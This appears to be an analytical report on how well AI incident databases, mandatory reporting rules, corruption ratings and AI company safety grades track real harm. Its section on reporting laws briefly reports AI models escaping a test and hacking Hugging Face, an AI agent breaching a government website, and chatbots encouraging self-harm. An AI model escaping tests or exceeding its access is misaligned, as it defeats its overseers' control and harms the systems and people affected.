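RiskNet is about 30 times as large as the AI Incident Database, but this ratio doesn't measure the amount of harm in the world. The collections also count different things. AIAAIC counts reports, several of which can concern one event, and the OECD includes events in which nobody was harmed. Zhang and colleagues applied their test for concrete events to the two older collections, and about 68% of the reports from the AI Incident Database and 60% of those from AIAAIC passed.

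The total also depends heavily on how reports are grouped into incidents. Suppose report A matches report B, and B matches C. If software puts all three together, one bad match can merge two unrelated events, and further bad matches can add more. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule, they got a single "incident" containing more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a strict rule, under which a report can join a group only if it matches every report already there. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the strict rule produced 476 because it split some of them. If it split incidents to the same degree in the full dataset, the 54,386 incidents counted there represent about 40,000 actual ones.

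The OECD monitor can also split one incident into several. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a month later may become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

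The choice of sources can also create trends. Two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, which begins in October 2023. A chart of RiskNet's reports by year would therefore tend to jump at that point even if incidents had not become more common. Zhang and colleagues advise users to treat the counts as observations of the available media, not as an exhaustive measure of harm.

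### What a rising count can mean

After an analyst removes duplicates and mistaken entries, the remaining count is still the product of exposure, the rate of harm per use and the reporting probability. To compare two years, the analyst can write each factor as the ratio of its value in the second year to its value in the first. Say a database records 100 incidents in one year and 180 in the next, while use of the systems triples and the reporting probability stays the same. Recorded incidents have grown by a factor of 1.8 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate of harm per use has changed by a factor of 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. Each use has become 40% less likely to cause a recorded kind of harm, but total harm has still risen by 80%, which matters to the people harmed and to anyone who has to pay for it.

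The analyst doesn't need to know the reporting probability in this example, only that it stayed constant. A database that records 1% of incidents every year gives the same trend as one that records half. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures for this reason. But the estimated trend is wrong if the reporting probability changes. If it had doubled because journalists became more interested in AI, the rate per use would have fallen by 70%. If it had halved because such stories were no longer news, the rate would have risen by 20%.

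News coverage often reports incident counts without adjusting for growth in use. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and presented this as part of the evidence that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. But AI use was also growing quickly over roughly the same period. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024, from 140 million to 300 million. This growth doesn't prove that AI became safer per use, because ChatGPT is only one product and many of the incidents didn't involve it, but it does make the 50% figure weak evidence that AI became more dangerous.

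The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring them this way partly corrects for growing media attention, but the volume of AI news is a poor proxy for exposure to AI, because a product launch can generate thousands of articles before anybody uses the product.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing factors for chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to their estimate of American users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly to estimate that 2.4 million of these conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations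 rose by about two-thirds even though their share fell from 60% to 33%.

These figures are uncertain because they extend one company's data to all its competitors, including the role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers, and because OpenAI published nothing comparable on its older models. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, they got a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use had grown, a 10% probability that both had risen, and a 32% probability that the data couldn't settle the matter. Still, the estimates show how little of this harm the databases contain. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and only six of those described individual cases. Unlike deaths and lawsuits, a bad answer that only the user sees almost never gets recorded.

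### The self-driving test

To test whether a news-based count follows real events, researchers need a second, more complete record. California has one for self-driving car collisions, which companies must report within ten days or face penalties. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these reports with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, starting from 2019.

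The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so the collision reports account for only about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in the database. Slow reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. Shifting the database's series by two months gave the best match, but the correlation was still 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction produced a statistically significant result.

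The researchers also tried a coarser comparison, in case the database captured broad changes but not monthly ones. They used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which is barely better than chance.

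The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the AI Incident Database showed no sign that a large fleet had stopped operating. The database's average level of self-driving incidents rose over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage, though the increase was not statistically significant.

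California's collision count doesn't measure danger either. Cruise's collisions disappeared because its cars stopped driving, not because they had become safer. Analysts need the miles driven to distinguish safer cars from less driving.

### Adding the miles

Abraham and colleagues had mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that time, self-driving cars drove 23.4 million miles autonomously in California and the database gained 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was essentially flat, while the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month.

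Over four years, that decline would total about 1.1 fewer incidents per million miles, a large drop compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if there were no real trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The researchers suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The estimated decline fits that explanation, but the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

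Abraham and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in the rate. It uses miles only from California but incidents from several places, so if a company expands into Texas, a crash there raises its rate even though its miles there aren't counted. The researchers also adjusted only the database's incidents for mileage, so they didn't test whether a news-based rate would track the rate of mandatory reports better than the raw counts did.

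### How far the result carries

News-based counts can fail to measure a trend even when the events are physical, happen on public streets and involve vehicles marked with a company's name. But two features of the comparison made a poor result likely, and neither has much to do with biased reporting.

The small number of incidents limits how closely the two sources can agree. Suppose that collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and that journalists pick up one in fifteen completely at random. The news would be a fair sample of collisions, but the correlation between the monthly counts would be only about 0.4, because chance causes most of the variation in a series made up mostly of zeros and ones. The phase comparison had a similar limit. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, and these months were assigned a phase that never applied to California's reports,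 so the two could not match. Even perfect agreement in all the other months would have given a kappa of about 0.4. The actual results of 0.123 and 0.062 are well below these limits, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

The two sources also weren't counting the same things. The 75 incidents in the full set included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features, and a case in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards a wildfire. Neither would appear in a Californian report on test cars. Meanwhile, most minor bumps in San Francisco don't interest newspapers. A comparison limited to serious collisions in California might have produced a much better match.

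The result could be too pessimistic for some other harms. If nearly every event of one kind makes the news, as with deaths that lead to lawsuits against a chatbot company, the reporting probability is high and has less room to change. Random noise also matters less for kinds of harm with many entries. Some kinds enter the record faster than others. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, whereas half of deepfake incidents since 2021 were in the database within a day. Abraham and colleagues also argue that experts can learn things from reading individual reports that they couldn't learn from a count.

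The result is probably too optimistic for hidden harms. A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, while the victim of a successful voice-cloning scam may not realise that the voice was fake. No regulator collects complete records of hidden harms, so nobody can run the same test on them. It would be wrong to assume that the correlation for these harms is also 0.123, and there is no good reason to assume that it is high.

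### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting could fix part of the problem, because it makes the share of incidents that get reported larger and steadier. Several laws now require it for AI, but most will add little to the public record.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No guaranteed publication |
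| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No guaranteed publication |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A few developers of the most advanced models | No individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | No guaranteed publication |
| California's self-driving rules | In force | Companies testing on public roads | Collisions and miles driven |

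The European rules have the widest reach, because "high-risk" systems include those used in areas such as hiring and credit. An amendment postponed the duties for these systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so a steady flow of reports is unlikely before the end of 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even then the reports will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. The legal definition of a "serious incident" also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The reports may help a regulator investigate a particular failure, but outsiders won't be able to calculate a trend from them.

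The American state laws cover much less. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws apply to a handful of companies and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Illinois has since adopted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). With thresholds this high, a year with no reports could still include a great deal of everyday harm, as well as near misses that fell just short of the legal definition.

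California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover a serious near miss in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to matter for AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

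Companies appear to know about far more incidents than the public record contains. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a company may investigate something too trivial for any database to accept. But if even one in ten of those investigations turned up a real incident, there would be thousands of them.

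Some companies publish incidents voluntarily. OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, and disclosed six more such cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). These reports can be more detailed than anything a journalist could find out. But they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that looks hard for problems and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

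After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website in June 2026, the country's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reporting, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. The details of its reporting rules will determine whether the new data can show a trend. For example, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, but it doesn't collect matching figures for miles driven, so a rise in crashes could just mean more driving. Of the rules in the table, only California's for self-driving cars also requires companies to report how much their systems are used.

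## How closely do corruption ratings follow experienced corruption?

Several large surveys ask people directly about bribes, which gives researchers an independent check on expert corruption ratings, much as California's collision reports did for a news-based count of self-driving incidents. The ratings distinguish countries where officials often demand bribes from countries where they almost never do. They are much less reliable for comparing countries with similar amounts of bribery, and they partly reflect other factors, such as national wealth.

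### Two ways to measure corruption

The Corruption Perceptions Index and its main rival, the World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator, both combine other organisations' ratings. The *Online Appendix to “What Do Corruption Indices Measure?”* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) lists the sources for 2000. The World Bank used 15: ten expert assessments, four surveys of businesspeople and one survey of households. The Corruption Perceptions Index used 16, of which 12 were business surveys. Those 12 came from only five surveys, because Transparency International counted different years of the same survey as separate sources.

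The sources behind the Corruption Perceptions Index and the World Bank's corruption index don't all measure the same thing. One business survey asked whether firms commonly made irregular payments for permits and licences. The Economist Intelligence Unit assessed corruption among public officials. A risk consultancy scored "Mentality", which combined corruption with xenophobia, nationalism and nepotism. Pinková and Jusko's *Experts and Questions* (2021) found that for Central Europe in 2018, the Corruption Perceptions Index used ten sources and the World Bank's index used 14. They shared nine, so agreement between the indices is poor evidence that either is right.

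In experience surveys, people report events. The International Crime Victims Survey places its question about bribe demands among questions about crimes such as bicycle theft and armed robbery, which encourages people to report what happened to them rather than judge the state of the country. Transparency International also runs an experience survey, the Global Corruption Barometer. Respondents are first asked whether anyone in their household has dealt with the police, the courts or other public bodies in the past year, and then whether they paid a bribe. The first question measures exposure, because only people who deal with officials can pay them bribes.

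These answers also contain errors. Paying a bribe is a crime in many countries, so some people will deny it, and others will misremember when it happened. Researchers can also be unsure whether to believe a surprising result. Donchev and Ujhelyi dropped Albania from their data for 2000 because 75% of respondents there reported a bribe demand, which they considered unrealistic. In the Global Corruption Barometer's surveys between 2006 and 2016, 71% of Albanian respondents who had dealt with officials said their household had paid a bribe. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, but the later figure makes the earlier one seem more plausible.

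### Bribery predicts ratings until wealth is added

For their main test, Donchev and Ujhelyi took the share of people reporting a bribe demand in each of 43 countries and used it to predict the World Bank's rating. They rescaled the rating so that higher scores mean more corruption and one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how far countries typically lie from the average. They then added other facts about the countries in stages:

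| Traits included alongside bribery | Change in rating if 10 more people in 100 face a bribe demand | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | 60% |
| Legal tradition, colonial past, religion, ethnic diversity, resource exports | +0.49 | 76% |
| The same, plus income per person | −0.01 | 86% |
| The same, plus long-standing democracy and federal government | +0.07 | 89% |

On its own, bribery explains 60% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of about 0.77). Someone who wants to know only whether Finland or Uganda has more bribery can rely on the index. But in the lower rows, which compare countries with similar incomes and histories, more bribery barely changes the rating. The final estimate of 0.07 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval is below a third of a standard deviation.

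Corruption ratings can differ from the amount of bribery people report. About 5% of Argentines and 18% of Colombians reported a bribe demand in 2000, yet the two countries were next to each other in the World Bank's corruption ranking. Latvia and Ukraine had similar amounts of bribery, at 15% and 17%, but the World Bank rated Latvia almost a standard deviation better. Latvia was richer, had more Protestants and depended less on exporting natural resources, and each of these traits is associated with better ratings among countries with the same level of bribery.

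Several of these effects are large. According to the estimates in the last row, doubling a country's income improves its rating by about 0.24 standard deviations, and having been a democracy continuously since 1950 improves it by 0.56. A British legal tradition improves it by 0.28, more than the estimated effect of cutting the share of people facing bribe demands by 30 percentage points.

Donchev and Ujhelyi also found that larger countries received worse ratings than smaller ones with the same rate of bribery. Raters may be responding to the number of cases they hear about. If 10% of people face bribe demands, a country of 100 million has ten times as many incidents as a country of 10 million. Ratings also respond less to further increases in bribery as it becomes more common. In a version of the analysis without the other traits, a rise in the bribery rate from zero to 10% worsens the rating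 by about 1.4 standard deviations, while a rise from 10% to 20% worsens it by about 0.7. The indices are therefore least informative about the most corrupt countries, which are often the ones where aid donors most want to measure progress.

Income might predict ratings in the table because raters use it as a shortcut, or because poor countries really do have more of the kinds of corruption that the bribery question misses. The regression can't separate these explanations. Income and the other traits also account for 76% of the variation in bribery itself, which leaves only about a quarter for the final estimate of the link between bribery and ratings. Donchev and Ujhelyi checked for this problem and did not find it severe. They also repeated the analysis with a different experience measure, the share of revenue that firms in 58 countries said companies like theirs paid to officials. The link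 with ratings was again strong on its own and almost vanished once income was included, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the household survey caused the result.

### A rational rater can discount experience

Donchev and Ujhelyi show that the link between experience and perception can be weak even when people's judgement is sound. Suppose a perfectly rational person wants to estimate the true level of corruption, C, which is the number of bribe demands an average resident faces in a year. This person expects a level X based on the country's wealth, history and institutions. The true level differs from X by µ, so C = X + µ. The person's own experience, E, differs from the average resident's by luck, ε, so E = C + ε. Both µ and ε average zero and are independent of each other. Their variances, which measure their spread, are σµ² and σ².

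The rater starts from X and moves some fraction w of the way towards their own experience:

estimate = X + w(E − X)

Since E − X equals µ + ε, subtracting the true level leaves an error of wε − (1 − w)µ. The average squared error is therefore w²σ² + (1 − w)²σµ². A small w makes the rater ignore real differences between countries, and a large w makes them mistake luck for information. To find the best compromise, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

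2wσ² − 2(1 − w)σµ² = 0, which gives w = σµ² / (σµ² + σ²)

If µ and ε follow normal distributions, no other way of using the experience has a smaller average squared error.

If σµ² is 1 and σ² is 9, personal luck varies much more than countries depart from expectations, and the weight on experience is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Someone who expected two bribe demands a year and faced seven would rationally estimate 2.5. A year without demands would lower the estimate only from 2 to 1.8.

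Averaging many people's estimates doesn't correct for an expectation they all share. If residents face four demands a year on average but everyone expects two, the average estimate will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.2. A survey of 100,000 people would give the same answer, because a larger sample only evens out differences in individual luck. An index built from these answers would understate the difference between this country and a similar one with less bribery by a factor of ten, even though each answer is perfectly rational.

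If someone could see the experiences of 100 randomly chosen residents, the variance due to luck in their average would fall from 9 to 0.09, and the rational weight on experience would rise to about 0.92. How closely experts should follow experience therefore depends on how much of it they see. By the same arithmetic, a rational reviewer who grades an AI company without access to its internal tests, and so has little direct evidence, would rely heavily on what companies of that kind are usually like.

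Under the model, some of the patterns in the data are rational, but others are not. A rational rater should use only traits that predict corruption. Donchev and Ujhelyi found that income was the only trait that robustly predicted less bribery, for both households and firms, whereas Protestantism and a British legal tradition were also associated with better World Bank ratings. The effect of country size doesn't fit the model either, because a rational rater would divide the number of cases by the population. These traits might still predict forms of corruption that neither survey measured, in which case raters would be right to use them.

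### What paying a bribe does to a person's opinion

Donchev and Ujhelyi examined whether the people who face bribe demands are the ones who think corruption is widespread, which country averages can't show. They used the crime survey's data on 11,248 people in 21 countries, mostly developing countries and new democracies, who had been asked about both their experiences and their perceptions. Respondents judged whether someone would probably need to offer a bribe or favour to each of 12 groups, mostly public employees such as police officers, judges and teachers. On average, 84% expected this of at least one group, but only 18% had faced a bribe demand themselves. The correlation between a person's experience and their perception score was 0.09. After allowing for education, age and other traits, people who had faced a demand named about one more group than those who hadn't.

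Other circumstances had comparable effects. Students named more groups than other people with the same experience. In a separate survey, firms with more than three competitors were about 15 percentage points more likely to call corruption a problem for their business, regardless of how much they paid in bribes. Smaller profits might make the same bribe hurt more, so this answer could accurately describe a firm's difficulties and still be a poor measure of how much bribery there is.

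A much larger study supports the finding that experience affects perceptions, but only modestly. Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt (2019), in *Perception vs. Experience*, analysed the answers of 184,018 people in 109 countries to the Global Corruption Barometer. They included only people whose household had dealt with at least one public body, and they counted a refusal to answer the bribery question as a yes. They measured perceptions by averaging each person's ratings of public institutions on a scale from 0 to 100.

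People from households that had paid a bribe gave corruption ratings 9.8 points higher than others with similar personal characteristics. Among people in the same country and year, the gap fell to 4.6 points, about a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation of 23.7 points. People whose households had bribed several kinds of official gave nearly the same ratings as those whose households had bribed only one.

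Differences between countries can be larger than this effect. In the United States, 3% of the sample reported a bribe and the average perceived-corruption score was 61, while in Rwanda 50% reported a bribe and the average was 44. Media freedom may help explain such cases. Gutmann and colleagues estimate that moving from the least to the most free end of their media-freedom scale raises perceived corruption by about 24 points at the same level of experienced corruption, probably because a free press exposes more scandals.

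Economic growth has the opposite effect. An extra percentage point of growth goes with a perception score about half a point lower, even when people have paid just as many bribes. The political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank had suspected this kind of bias in governance ratings. It could mislead anyone who uses ratings to study whether less corruption causes growth, because growth itself improves the ratings.

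Gutmann and colleagues find that people in democracies perceive more corruption than their experience would predict, while Donchev and Ujhelyi found that long-standing democracies got better ratings. The results may differ because the two studies used different raters. The World Bank's indicator relies mainly on experts and businesspeople, who may give democracies credit for good institutions, and the Barometer asks citizens, who read about the scandals. Across countries, the Barometer's perception scores correlate with the Corruption Perceptions Index at only 0.51. Gutmann and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for including people who had never dealt with an official, which could have made the effect of experience look smaller than it is.

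### Missing money in Indonesian roads

Bribery surveys rely on what people report. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) instead measures stolen materials in 477 Indonesian villages that built small roads with government grants in 2003 and 2004. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the amount each village claimed to have spent.

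Some materials disappear from any road without being stolen, as when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, his team built four test roads and measured the materials before and after construction. After this adjustment, an average of about 24% of the claimed spending on the village roads was missing. That figure depends on the test roads being typical, but comparisons between villages hardly depend on this assumption.

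Olken also asked 3,691 villagers how likely corruption was in their road project. About 36% either suspected some corruption or refused to answer, and he treated refusal as a sign of suspicion. Villagers were more suspicious where more money was missing, even after he allowed for their opinions of the village head and other officials. So they knew something about the road itself, but not much. If the share of money missing rose from 24% to 26.4%, the share of suspicious villagers would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

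Errors in the engineers' estimates could have hidden a stronger link. Olken tested for this by splitting each road's holes and price quotations into two equal groups and using one group to correct for random error in the other. The estimated link grew only slightly, from 0.109 to 0.128.

A better explanation is that officials stole in ways that villagers couldn't see. Villagers know what a truckload of sand costs, and they were more suspicious where the accounts listed inflated prices. But hardly anyone can tell by looking at a road how many truckloads went into it, and inflated quantities had no clear effect on suspicion. On average, inflated quantities accounted for almost all the missing money. Officials would have had good reason to choose this method because it was hard to detect, though Olken's evidence can't prove that this was why they chose it.

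Ratings could therefore stay accurate about the visible kinds of wrongdoing while total wrongdoing increases. They can also rank places in the wrong order. Ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption than others but had less money missing. People in these villages trusted their neighbours less and attended more meetings to monitor the project, so their distrust may have helped to prevent theft.

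The villages were also part of an experiment on reducing corruption. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points, but villagers' perceptions barely reflected the improvement. Inviting more villagers to monitoring meetings did little to reduce missing spending on average, yet it increased perceived corruption in some analyses. An evaluator with only the perception survey would have missed the benefit of the audits and might have concluded that the meetings did harm.

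Olken's study is unusually strong evidence because it measured corruption physically and assigned audits at random, although it surveyed villagers rather than experts and covered only one kind of road project in Java. It also shows that the weak relationship between perceived and actual corruption isn't limited to petty bribes, since inflating the accounts of a public project is closer to embezzlement.

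### Experts guess the bribery rate in eight African cities

Researchers can test experts directly by asking them to predict the results of an experience survey. *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* ("Can we trust the international databases on corruption?"; Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2006) describes such a test in eight African countries. Between 2001 and 2003, surveys in each country's main city asked a total of 35,534 adults whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. About 350 researchers, development workers, officials and politicians then estimated what percentage of residents had said yes.

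| Country (city) | Residents reporting corruption | Experts' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Niger (Niamey) | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| Benin (Cotonou) | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Togo (Lomé) | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Mali (Bamako) | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Senegal (Dakar) | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Burkina Faso (Ouagadougou) | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Madagascar (Antananarivo) | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire (Abidjan) | 16.5% | 58.2% |

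In the surveys, 13% of residents reported corruption, while the experts' average estimate was 52%. Almost all the experts (94%) guessed too high. They also ranked the countries poorly, with a correlation of −0.13 between their estimates and the survey results. They gave Burkina Faso the lowest estimate although it had one of the higher rates, and gave the highest to Togo, where the rate was below average.

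Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think it unlikely that fear led residents of Togo, then an authoritarian state, to hide their experiences of corruption, because the same residents criticised their government freely. Fewer than 10% said democracy worked well in their country, compared with an average of 61% across the region. The researchers suspect that experts' low opinion of Togo's political system influenced their estimates of bribery.

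The evidence that experts overestimated corruption is much stronger than the evidence that they ranked countries poorly. The overestimate is too large and consistent to be an accident of sampling. The 2005 Global Corruption Barometer found a higher average rate, 24%, in a different set of eight African countries, but even that is less than half of what the experts guessed. For ranking, a correlation of −0.13 across only eight countries has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.77 to 0.63, so a fairly strong positive link remains possible. The true rates also ranged only from 8% to 17%, and countries with similar rates are harder to rank.

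The experts' estimates did correlate with the World Bank's rating (0.67 once both scales run in the same direction), which suggests that the experts and the people behind the official ratings shared a general impression of each country. Knowing more didn't reliably make estimates more accurate. Specialists in governance gave estimates about six points lower than other respondents, which was closer to the truth, but people who claimed to know the country well gave estimates five to seven points higher. Political views mattered about as much. Respondents who preferred a limited role for the state overestimated bribery by about six points more than those who wanted the state to play a major part in the economy.

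The researchers recruited experts through professional networks, meetings, a newsletter and a website. This was not a random sample, and no complete list of experts exists to draw one from. About a fifth of respondents claimed no special knowledge of either governance or the country they chose. A more selective panel might have done better, but the governance specialists were still wrong by an average of 38 percentage points, so recruiting only governance specialists would not have fixed the problem.

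### Why Europe looks better

By contrast, Charron (2015), in *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?*, used a survey of 85,000 people in 24 European countries and found "remarkably high" consistency between reported experience of corruption, citizens' perceptions and expert ratings. He also found little sign that outside factors distorted perceptions. He argues that critics who worked mainly on developing countries have overstated the problem with perception measures.

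The range of bribery rates in Europe could explain part of the contrast with Africa. Among the EU countries in the Global Corruption Barometer data, the share of people reporting a bribe runs from 2% in Sweden to 35% in Romania. Raters need much less precision to put those two in the right order than to separate Benin from Togo. Europe also includes many countries with little corruption, and Donchev and Ujhelyi found that ratings respond most to experienced corruption in such countries. Experts may also know more about Europe, since its governments publish more and its journalists are freer to investigate.

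Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good result. Donchev and Ujhelyi's data show a strong link between bribery and ratings before they allow for income. That link is reassuring to researchers who want to know whether ratings and experience put countries in a similar order, but it doesn't show that ratings add information beyond a country's wealth. Charron checked for outside influences, but the comparison by Gutmann and colleagues indicates that richer regions in his data still had lower perceived corruption at the same level of experience, though there was no such effect between countries. They also object that he averaged answers by region and country before comparing them, and that his survey didn't identify people who had never dealt with the relevant officials.

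His results are good evidence that ratings can work where bribery varies widely and information is plentiful. They don't justify trusting small differences in a ranking or assuming that ratings work equally well elsewhere.

### Perhaps the experts see something else

Defenders of expert ratings have a strong reply to most of this evidence, which is that households deal with police officers and clerks, not with ministers who sell public contracts. Pinková and Jusko point out that experience surveys mainly capture street-level bribery, and that businesspeople and officials involved in larger schemes have good reason to keep quiet. A country could eliminate small bribes while its leaders steal large sums. Experts who rated that country poorly would be right, and the gap between their ratings and households' experience would reflect corruption that the surveys miss.

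The African study acknowledges that this objection partly applies to it. It shows that experts misjudged petty bribery, but the World Bank's indicator also covers embezzlement and the capture of the state by private interests, so a poor match with household surveys doesn't prove the indicator wrong. But hidden corruption among ministers can't explain why the experts guessed 52% for petty bribery instead of 13%, because they were asked for the same number that the household survey measured.

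Elsewhere, the defence works only if large-scale and petty corruption are distributed differently across countries. Gutmann and colleagues see little support for that in earlier research, which suggests that the two usually occur together. If so, countries with more petty bribery should have worse ratings even if experts are thinking only about corrupt ministers, and the weak link between ratings and experienced corruption remains a problem. Donchev and Ujhelyi's results for firms support the same conclusion, although a survey question about unofficial payments would still miss a minister who awards contracts to a relative.

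If the two kinds of corruption don't occur together, the index makers can't justify giving each country a single number. When a country has honest police and a corrupt cabinet, a combined score doesn't show readers which of the two is corrupt. The defence therefore supports the experts' judgement but weakens the case for the index. It is also hard to test, because unless someone measures large-scale corruption independently, as Olken did with corruption in small road projects, any gap between ratings and experience could be attributed to crimes that only experts can see.

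### The argument over democratic decline

Donchev and Ujhelyi warned that measures of democracy and press freedom might have the same weakness, because many of them also rely on country experts' judgement. This concern became prominent when expert ratings began to show democracy declining worldwide.

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, compared expert ratings of democracy with things that can be counted, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The countable indicators showed little global decline over the previous decade, while the expert ratings had fallen. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of all the news coverage of democratic decline. They didn't claim to have proved this, and accepted that leaders might be undermining democracy in ways that only informed judgement can detect.

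Scholars from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which produces some of the most widely used expert codings, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen and colleagues, 2024). They argued that countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. They also disputed that experts' growing pessimism could explain the decline in V-Dem's data.

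The V-Dem scholars' point about coverage is serious. A government can fill the electoral commission with loyalists and have its allies buy the main television stations while still holding elections on schedule, and it may even lose one occasionally. A count of election defeats would change slowly, if at all, even though elections had become less fair. But ratings would also fall while counts held steady if only the experts' mood had changed, so the gap alone doesn't show which has happened.

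Comparing a country's ratings across years, unlike comparing countries in the same year, also requires experts' standards to stay the same over time. Ratings that are always too harsh by the same amount can still show whether a country is improving, but if experts become stricter, its ratings can fall even when nothing has changed. Researchers could look for a shift in standards by having new experts rate old and recent years together, without seeing the earlier scores. However, the new experts would know what happened later in each country, and might see warning signs in the old years that nobody noticed at the time.

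## Does reputation colour the safety grades of AI companies?

Corruption ratings partly follow a country's wealth, and the safety grades of AI companies could similarly follow reputation. A reviewer who trusts a company might read a vague safety policy more generously than a reviewer who distrusts it. In the AI Safety Index, companies that do well in one domain do well in nearly all of them. Reputation bias could produce this pattern, but it could also arise if reviewers relied on what companies disclose, or if some companies really were more careful about everything.

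### How the index is made

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence by company and indicator. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise.

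The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain but sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers can weigh conflicting evidence differently. Suppose a company has an excellent whistleblowing policy, worth 4 points, and a poor record of treating whistleblowers, worth 1. A reviewer who weighs the two equally gives 2.5, between a C+ and a B−. One who puts 80% of the weight on the policy gives 3.4, slightly more than a B+. Reviewers did find that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the companies' policies.

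To reduce bias, the Institute used the same search procedure for every company, set absolute grading standards instead of ranking companies against each other, and explained Chinese regulation in the sheets so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western publication habits. But the reviewers know which company they are grading, and discuss the companies by name in their comments.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
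|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
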